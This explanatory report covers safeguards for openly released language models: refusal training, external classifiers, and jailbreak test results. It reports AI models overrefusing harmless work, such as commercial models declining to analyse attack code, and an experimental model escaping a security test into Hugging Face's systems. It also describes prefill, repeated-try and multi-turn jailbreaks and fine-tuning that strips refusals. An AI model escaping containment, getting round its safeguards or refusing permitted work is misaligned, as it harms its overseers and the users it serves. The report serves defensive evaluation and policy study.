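# Safeguards for openly released AI models: external classifiers, resistance to adversarial prompts, and who is responsible for misuse

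## What changes when a model's weights are published?

A trained large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the calculation they define predicts text well. To answer a question, a computer converts the words to numbers, passes them through layers of weights to produce the next fragment of a word, and repeats. The weights hold what the model has learned, including any tendency to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two models OpenAI gave away, reports that the larger one has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. The finished file is only about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip, so copying the model costs little compared with making it.

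Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, as OpenAI does for its strongest models. Customers use these models through a hosted service. They send text to the company's servers through a website or a programming interface (API) and get text back, but they never receive the weights. With an open-weight model, the organisation that trained it (the releaser) publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

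People often call models with published weights "open source", but most are less open than the term suggests. Lambert, a researcher who builds language models, reserves the term in the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) for releases that also include the training data and code, so that outsiders can study or repeat the whole process. A few research models, such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, meet that standard. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing data hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model. The licence doesn't change much either, because it can forbid a use but can't stop the model from running. Some licences, like those on DeepSeek's models, permit nearly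 everything, while Meta's Llama comes with an acceptable use policy. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this.

### Why people want open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many benefits of publishing weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models. Some research on how models work inside needs direct access to the weights, which an API does not give. Outsiders can audit a model for flaws and check the releaser's claims about it. An organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own premises or without an internet connection. Developers can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, for a language or trade that the big companies neglect. The capacity to build with advanced AI also spreads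 beyond a few firms and countries.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows a benefit that is easy to overlook. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial American models to help analyse the attack, Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports, but these refused to look at some of the malicious code. A Chinese open-weight model did the job. (The same willingness would of course be useful to an attacker.)

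Days after news of the break-in, a group of companies including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against banning open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, noted that Anthropic had not. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of them also have a financial interest in the outcome. But they concede that the main difficulty with publishing weights is that the developer no longer controls them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

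That difficulty matters more because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated a model that Z.ai released in June 2026 as roughly equal overall to one that OpenAI had released the previous December. On cyber tasks, the Z.ai model matched an Anthropic model from February, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on its narrower cyber tests. How much harm a release adds also depends on the other models and tools that would-be attackers already have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added harm the marginal risk and cautions that small increases can add up to a large one.

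### Where a safeguard can sit

Safeguards can be placed in a model's weights or in the software and organisation that run the model. CAISI calls these model-level and system-level safeguards. Refusal training is a model-level safeguard. The releaser shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, and the resulting habit is copied whenever the weights are. System-level safeguards include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, logs, usage limits for each customer, and staff who close accounts.

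Suppose someone asks a hosted service for a convincing set of fake bank messages for stealing passwords, and the service uses both external classifiers and a model trained to refuse harmful requests. An external classifier, a separate model that only judges text, checks the request and may block it before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model will probably refuse. Suppose the person then rewrites the request as an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, which is input written to get help that the model would refuse if asked directly, and the model complies. A second classifier checks the answer and may stop it from reaching the person. If that fails too, the service still has a log of suspicious attempts tied to one account. Staff can ban the account and improve the classifiers for every other customer.

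The same person could instead download an open-weight model and run it at home. The model may well refuse a plain request. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But no classifier checks the prompt or the response, and no provider logs the attempts or can close the person's account. The person can try a hundred versions of the prompt, or have a program try a hundred thousand, until one works, without anyone else knowing.

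System-level safeguards therefore depend more on who runs the model than on which model it is. Z.ai also offers GLM-5.2 as a hosted service, but CAISI's testers downloaded the weights and ran them without added safeguards, as someone hosting the model themselves would. They tested the American models with the classifiers that the public gets. They warn that results from Z.ai's own service might have differed, especially on safeguards.

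### Four consequences of release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why open-weight models are so hard to manage. Four of its reasons follow directly from publishing the weights.

**Users can switch off external safeguards.** Some releasers publish a classifier with the model, but it is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. Casper and colleagues call this trivial to do. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same point but says such tools are still worth releasing, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give developers something ready-made to build into products.

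**Users can tamper with the weights.** Adversarial prompts are a problem for closed and open models alike, but only someone who can change the weights can train the refusals away or train harmful skills in. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models on public sites that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make the work burdensome. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

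**Nobody can recall or patch the downloaded copies.** Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It can't do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A releaser can take down the download page, which slows the spread, or publish a safer successor and hope that people switch.

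**Nobody can monitor use centrally.** The provider of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and enforce its rules. The releaser of an open-weight model cannot see what happens on other people's machines and, as Tse and colleagues add, cannot trace misuse back to its source. This makes it a bigger problem that released weights cannot be recalled. When a hosted provider catches an attack, it can fix the system for every user. A releaser may not hear of the attack, and any fix it makes reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it.

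Much open-weight use still passes through a company's servers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026. The companies running those models could each screen and log the traffic they handle.

### Who sees what

Several other parties may stand between the releaser and the user. Downstream developers change the model or build it into something. They include modifiers, who alter the weights and pass on the result, and deployers, who offer the model to users in a working product. Some hosts store the files for download, while others run the model and sell access to it.

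| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Its own training and test results; some download counts | What the model learns, whether and when to publish, the licence, the next version |
| Modifier | Its own changes | The altered weights, including whether the refusals survive |
| Host that stores files | Uploads, descriptions, download counts | Whether a file stays on its site |
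| Host that runs the model | Prompts and answers on its servers | Classifiers, logs, rate limits, bans |
| Deployer | What its own users send and receive | Choice of model, instructions to it, classifiers, user accounts |
| User of a product | The answers | The prompts |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Moonshot, which releases the Kimi models, continues to sell access to them after other companies start hosting the same weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Someone who runs a private copy is modifier, host and user at once, and nobody further up the chain can intervene.

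A party that has a power listed in the table may not use it well. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules because there are so many. Each party also sees only part of the system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary company's support chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component looks up recent messages about deadlines, another firm's classifier labels the situation a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply to match. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, even though no component malfunctioned, and no single party saw the whole process. Having open weights would not have helped much, because the problem arose in what other people had built around the model.

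### Three cases

Whether a safeguard is worth anything depends on who is running the model and what they want from it. Three situations need separate treatment.

The first is a careful deployer facing hostile users. A bank, for example, might run an open-weight model behind its customer chat and put classifiers on its inputs and outputs. A hostile customer can send adversarial prompts but can't change the bank's copy of the weights or its classifiers. The customer's position is the same as with a closed model, except that they can download the same weights and practise on them first. OpenAI is addressing this kind of deployer when it warns that developers and businesses will, in some contexts, need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It called the gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems.

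Some careless deployers install the model and add no safeguards of their own. Their users are protected only by the model's refusal training, which may be weaker if the deployer has fine-tuned the model without testing it again. It is hard to say how common this is. In a trade press article, *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) argues that lower costs, privacy and control are driving adoption while many organisations neglect the risks. This is one commentator's judgement, not a count, but the pool of possible deployers is large, since 79% of developers in a survey reported by Mozilla used open models. Careless deployers are not trying to defeat the safeguards, so a classifier that came with the model and was switched on by default might help considerably.

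In the last case, an attacker runs a private copy of the model. The same classifier gives no protection, because the attacker will not install it. The only safeguards left are those in the weights themselves, and attackers can spend as long as they need trying to remove them. The main limits are skill and hardware. Tse and colleagues think that for the largest models, only well-resourced groups pose this danger, because running and fine-tuning them takes serious computing power. CAISI did need data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, but the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

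## How easily do open-weight models give way to adversarial prompts?

Several of the strongest open-weight models refuse almost every harmful request made plainly, but comply with almost every one when the tester uses an adversarial prompt. Some of the starkest measurements come from FAR.AI, a California nonprofit that attacks AI models to test their safeguards.

### Direct requests and attacks

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model whose general abilities CAISI had placed about eight months behind the frontier. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then ran three attacks, and the success rates in every domain were between 98% and 100%.

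None of the attacks took much skill. The quickest took about fifteen minutes and required only the ability to type a prompt. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The second took about 45 minutes to develop and also required access to the system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The third took about two and a half hours and required both that access and control over how the model's answer begins, which some programming interfaces allow. An attacker can reuse the public attack word for word on one request after another, so each harmful answer after the first takes almost no extra effort.

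FAR.AI ran all of these tests through DeepSeek's hosted service, so the results measure the model together with any filter on the service. If a filter caught some of the direct requests, the model on its own might refuse fewer than 100% of them. The attacks got past both the model and any filter, so they should work at least as well on a downloaded copy with no filter, assuming the service runs the same weights that DeepSeek published. Agarwal (2026), in a one-person study titled *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, found such a filter active when Moonshot hosted its Kimi K3 model and none when another company hosted the same weights.

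In an older test, which CAISI reported in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for a set of American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so no company filter can have affected the 94%. Filters may have affected the American result, because most of those models were closed ones that outsiders can reach only through a hosted service, though the set also included the open-weight gpt-oss.

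Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing hacking material from its training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). FAR.AI's newest result comes from tests of this model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers tried to bypass its safeguards. The attacker needed control over the start of the answer and one short piece of text, the same for every request. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights has that control, unlike a customer typing into an ordinary chat window.

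A developer choosing a model for a product would learn almost nothing about its resistance to adversarial prompts from the 0.3% figure. This is why *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, reports both the share of unsafe answers to plain requests and the share under attack.

### What the percentages count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and work the next time, and testers have to decide how to count mixed results. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two common rules, which are to average over all the tries or to count a request as a success if any try worked. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which an attack has to keep working on the same request, and warns that rates can drop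 sharply as the standard gets stricter.

How testers count repeated tries can affect the reported success rate more than the attack itself does. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time on any one try, and testers make five independent tries at each request. The average success rate is 30%. If one success is enough, the rate is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If all five tries must succeed, it is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%.

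If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of working within 90 tries. They also tested repeated requests without any attack, putting 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, a small and now old open-weight model. It gave no harmful answers when asked once, but when asked each question 100 times at ordinary settings, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, as judged by another AI model. One of the researchers read the answers and put the share at roughly 42%.

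Counting an attack as successful if any try works is realistic when the attacker has a private copy of the model and can retry unseen. The average success rate across tries matters more for a bank's customer chat, since staff may notice the failed tries.

Most testers also use a program to judge whether an answer is harmful, and different programs give very different results. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same family of attack in three ways, across 150 combinations of request and model. A check for common refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, a classifier that other researchers had trained to rate risk counted 62.7%, and a language model instructed to look for specific and convincing help counted 2.7%. When the researchers read one model's 50 final answers, they found that 31 only restated the request, neither refusing nor helping.

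Automated judges can also miss harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the answers that people considered harmful, though about one in six of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Three general chat models, told to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65%. If the worst of them were used as the judge, a model that often gives way to adversarial prompts could appear to resist nearly all of them.

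FAR.AI's short account of the DeepSeek test doesn't name the judge or give the number of requests. This matters because a lax judge alone can produce a figure like 96%. FAR.AI does report that the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so garbled answers probably don't explain the figure.

In a larger FAR.AI study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction. They used 23 attacks, each in five versions, all of which required control over the start of the model's answer. They counted an attack as successful on a request if any of its five versions worked. A version worked only if two separate guard models agreed that the answer was harmful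 and one of them also scored it at least 0.8 out of 1 for how much it would help.

To separate the effect of the attacks from that of repeated tries, the researchers also made each request 115 times without any attack, matching the number of tries with attacks. Some models gave way to repetition alone, including DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful help on 83% of the requests. Others resisted well until they were attacked. Among the large recent models, the single best attack succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. When the researchers counted every request on which at least one of the 23 attacks worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models. It was 75% for the most resistant, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next that reasons before it answers. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

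These rules fit an attacker who has a private copy of the model and can try 115 variations in an afternoon, but they are less informative about a customer who has only a chat window.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

The closest thing to a test of that customer comes from Cisco, a networking and security company. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models through prompts alone. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 separate adversarial prompts with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, a program pursued a harmful goal through a conversation, typically of five to ten turns, and adapted its prompts to the model's answers.

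| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, single-prompt attacks succeed 13% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64%. Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful, but the ratios in their own figures range from about 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The models also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. Gemma resisted single prompts less well than Qwen but multi-turn attacks far better. The researchers credit Google's attention to safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest of the eight models, and a model that small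 may lose track of the conversation.

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the conversation itself. The two tests used different requests, 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection in one and 96 harmful goals in the other, and a conversation gives the attacker several chances where a single prompt gives one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the multi-turn attacks and judged whether they had worked. A stronger attacker would probably have done better, and the unchecked judgments could have been wrong in either direction. Cisco also sells the kind of guardrails that the report recommends. Even so, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain all of it, and a deployer who tests a chatbot only with single messages will probably overestimate its resistance to attack.

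Results for gpt-oss suggest that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more access to the model. Cisco's conversational attacker succeeded about 40% of the time against the smaller gpt-oss model. FAR.AI could control the start of the answer and try each request five times, and its best attack had a success rate above 90% against a gpt-oss model. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the requests and judges differed, but one would expect the attacker with more access to succeed more often.

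### Work that needs no disguise

All these tests concern requests for information. Models can now also act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks themselves, and their safeguards may not take effect at all when they do. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model by telling it to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and to attack a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task, and mentions no jailbreak.

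Yet GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's earlier test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro later refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct ones. The difference is probably that a criminal purpose isn't clear from a task such as exploiting a known flaw in a given program, since security staff ask for the same thing. A model can refuse almost every request that states bad intent and still do the work for anyone who leaves the intent out.

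The danger depends on how well the model can carry out attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack and finished it in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access, so the network test represents an attacker who can set up an agent and has already got inside a weakly defended company.

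The same assessment can't show whether closed models have better safeguards, because the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure what those models could do at their best.

### Closed models break too

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards on four leading hosted models. The researchers took 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 attacks at random and 500 more with expert guidance. In July 2026 they ran these attacks against the models to look for what they call universal jailbreaks, attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

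In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports that 63 of the random attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimates that finding one such attack by random search would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. With expert guidance, the number of successful attacks rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. No attack in the set worked universally on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way for either model, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

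The estimates are for an attacker who puts in little effort. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack step by step to the target's responses. These methods are often stronger, so a determined expert could still break the two models that held. Keeping the weights private is not enough to make a model robust, as the results for Grok and Gemini show, but the companies behind those two can still fix their services. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has defences, and it privately sent both companies the unredacted transcripts.

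## Why are open-weight models released without stronger resistance?

Organizations usually know that adversarial prompts work on the open-weight models they release. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. In the accompanying *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it acknowledges that Inkling occasionally complies with role-play and indirectly framed prompts about harmful topics. The company considers this normal for an open-weight model and encourages developers to use external classifiers with it. It doesn't say whether it could have made Inkling more resistant, or what the drawbacks would have been.

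Explaining why releasers don't do more takes some guesswork. Releasers point out that fine-tuning removes refusals, that the right limits vary by product, and that the weights should be used with other safeguards. The evidence that strict models frustrate honest users comes mostly from researchers and from a company that keeps its weights private. Outsiders add that competition discourages safety work, but a releaser has little reason to say so in a model card.

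### Fine-tuning can remove refusals

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Thinking Machines Lab's essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* likewise concludes that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are public. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) states that defending a model against fine-tuning is strictly harder than defending it against jailbreaks. Someone who has the weights can use adversarial prompts as well as fine-tuning, so the model would have to resist both, and resisting the prompts doesn't guarantee that it will resist fine-tuning.

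Not everyone who misuses a model is able and willing to fine-tune it, so robustness may be worthwhile even though an attacker can remove it cheaply. A releaser might still conclude that it isn't worth the effort. Neither company says this. Both mention how cheaply robustness can be removed to explain why they tested versions of their models with the refusals trained out.

Most people do not remove a model's safeguards by modifying its weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't modify weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Someone using a company's chatbot can't fine-tune the model, however skilled they are. If the company runs the model as released and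 adds no safeguards of its own, only the model's resistance to adversarial prompts protects its users.

A professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so ordinary users don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. For a small model that runs on a laptop, this largely defeats the case for robustness against people with private copies.

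The ability to remove safeguards matters less for the biggest models. Even compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory spread over several data-centre chips, so most people will use it through a host or a product. The operator of that service chooses which version to load, and customers can't swap in one with the safeguards removed.

Tse and colleagues also observe that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. They mean this as a warning, because the training is so easy to undo, but it is also a reason to do the training well. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open models with their safeguards removed, argues that responsible developers should build safeguards that hold under foreseeable adversarial pressure as well as by default. Developers have good reason not to count on this robustness against a determined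 attacker, who can defeat it by fine-tuning, but it is still worth including for everyone else.

### Stricter models refuse harmless requests

A model that has learned to be wary of the word "kill" may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python thread, which just means stopping part of a program. This is called over-refusal. Professional work raises harder cases, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why useful and dangerous biology are hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, worked from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Refusals can also hurt people defending against cyberattacks, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyze the code used to attack it.

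Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) set out to measure both sides of this trade-off in *FORTRESS*. Human testers working with Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, wrote 500 adversarial prompts, each a single message. Of these, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern crime and fraud. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject. In one pair, about a 1950 robbery in Boston, the harmless prompt asks what happened, and the adversarial one also asks how thieves would get past today's security systems.

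For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether it names specific ingredients for explosives. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the answer's risk score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes. The model's risk score is the average across all 500 prompts. For the harmless twins, a single AI judge counts refusals.

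Developers may subtract both numbers from 100 so that higher is better. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, does this, and Thinking Machines Lab appears to do the same for Inkling. If so, an adversarial score of 78% means that the judges found, on average, 22% of the harmful content they were looking for, not that the model refused 78% of the prompts.

The Inkling card also includes results from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) created in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because researchers were exaggerating how well their jailbreaks worked. It combines a set of forbidden requests with an automated grader. According to the instructions that Nguyen and colleagues reprint, the grader checks whether the model refused and then rates how convincing and specific the answer is. Thinking Machines Lab describes StrongREJECT as a test of unambiguously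 harmful requests and seems to have used those requests without any jailbreak, which is slightly odd for a benchmark created to evaluate jailbreaks.

| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
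| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The StrongREJECT column barely helps in choosing between these models, because all nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that when other testers combined StrongREJECT with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60.

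The FORTRESS scores show some trade-off among the open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro resists adversarial prompts least and answers the most harmless questions. But the trade-off looks small at this end of the range. Inkling scores 42 points higher than DeepSeek's model on the adversarial prompts and only 2.6 points lower on the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 harmless questions on these sensitive subjects, DeepSeek's model would refuse about 15 and Inkling about 41, and most products receive few questions of this kind. GLM 5.2 would refuse about 100 and still resist less well than Inkling. Different companies trained these models in different ways, so the scores don't show exactly what DeepSeek would lose by making its own model stricter. But they make it hard to argue that a model has to score as low as 36% on the adversarial prompts to be helpful.

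GPT 5.6 Sol resists the adversarial prompts better than every open model while refusing only 19 in 1,000 harmless questions. Claude Fable 5 resists them even better but refuses 449 in 1,000. If both models had been tested without external safeguards, these results would suggest that the last few points of resistance require refusing far more harmless questions.

Open-weight models probably are released with stronger resistance than this question assumes. Anthropic offers one model as both Fable 5 and, to a few trusted partners, Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights and that Fable 5 adds classifiers that block work in high-risk fields. When Anthropic tested areas such as user wellbeing and political bias, it found that the underlying model very rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked.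 Thinking Machines Lab published its comparison in July, before Anthropic loosened the biology classifier.

The biology block cannot be the whole explanation, though. A score of 55.1% means that Fable 5 turned away about 225 of the 500 harmless prompts, but only about 30 of the 500 are about biology, and only 180 are about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Other classifiers, or the model itself, must account for the rest, unless Thinking Machines Lab used a different set of prompts. The score could also depend on how the lab counted blocked requests. Fable 5 normally passes these to a less capable Claude model, which might well have answered a harmless question, and the card doesn't specify whether such an answer counted as a refusal.

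Thinking Machines Lab also does not state whether it tested the closed models with their external safeguards on. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers added, so some of those classifiers must have been active. OpenAI and Google serve their closed models only through hosted services, where filters may have affected the scores. A developer releasing open weights therefore can't assume that training alone would reproduce GPT 5.6 Sol's result.

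The original FORTRESS tests give better evidence of how much resistance a model's weights can provide. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, had a risk score of 22.65 and refused 5.0% of harmless prompts, which Knight and colleagues rate as similar to the strongest closed models of the time. On the scale used in the table, those results are about 77% and 95%, almost the same as Inkling's two years later. Meta's later Llama 4 Maverick did much worse, with a risk score of 41.89. Newer models are therefore not always more robust, and the developer's priorities seem to matter more than the release date.

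All these scores somewhat overstate the models' resistance. The testers wrote the prompts in the spring of 2025 to defeat the models of that time, and the prompts have been public ever since. FORTRESS also leaves out hacking and multi-turn conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 36.0% is already low, but Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers from it at least 98% of the time with attacks they had picked for it. Inkling's 78.0% would probably fall too if someone attacked it with similar effort.

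Developers can also usually reduce over-refusal with more work. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology requests then triggered the fallback to a weaker model about 85% less often. The new classifier still blocks professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology, so some loss of helpfulness remains even after careful tuning.

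### The deployer knows the product

The releaser of an open-weight model can't foresee all its uses, and different uses need different safeguards. A homework app for children should refuse things that a tool for crime novelists should write, and a security company needs a model that will discuss malicious code. In a passage that Cisco quotes, Meta puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". OpenAI says that other organisations will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe. Thinking Machines Lab sees customisation as the whole purpose of Inkling, and believes that people doing a job know best what AI should do in it.

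This argument is persuasive about where a model's limits should lie, but it has little to do with whether the model keeps to them under pressure. Suppose the maker of the homework app instructs its model never to discuss weapons. If a pupil can get around that instruction by pasting in a jailbreak from social media, the developer hasn't gained more control. Strict and permissive deployers will both want their chosen limits to hold, so robustness is useful to both.

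The argument is also weakest for the most harmful requests. Products differ in how they handle profanity, medical advice and fictional violence, but very few need a model that will help a stranger build a chemical weapon. The attacks described earlier succeeded on requests of that kind. A releaser could make the model's refusals of such requests hard to bypass and leave decisions about nearly all other requests to the deployer.

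The argument for a permissive default also fits badly with the claim that refusals are easy to train away. If they are, a specialist company that finds a strict default too restrictive can loosen it fairly cheaply. A careless company that receives a permissive model is unlikely to make it more resistant, which is harder because it takes a supply of attacks to train on and people who know how to test the result. A strict default therefore seems safer. However, fine-tuning a model of Inkling's size is cheap only by the standards of companies that own or rent a lot of hardware, so a small deployer may be stuck with the releaser's default.

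### Filters belong around the weights

Closed-model companies don't rely on refusals alone, and some releasers argue that open weights shouldn't be judged as a finished product. OpenAI warns that some deployers of gpt-oss will need extra safeguards, which fits this view. Thinking Machines Lab considers Inkling's remaining weaknesses "best addressed with defense-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection, and names Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, as one layer developers can add.

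This is sound engineering advice. Even a measure much simpler than a classifier can help. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* shows that an instruction the developers' service automatically adds to every conversation raised the model's FORTRESS adversarial score from 58.4 to 67.0, with a score of 96.4 on the harmless prompts. The report concludes that safety always depends on a system and never just on a bare model.

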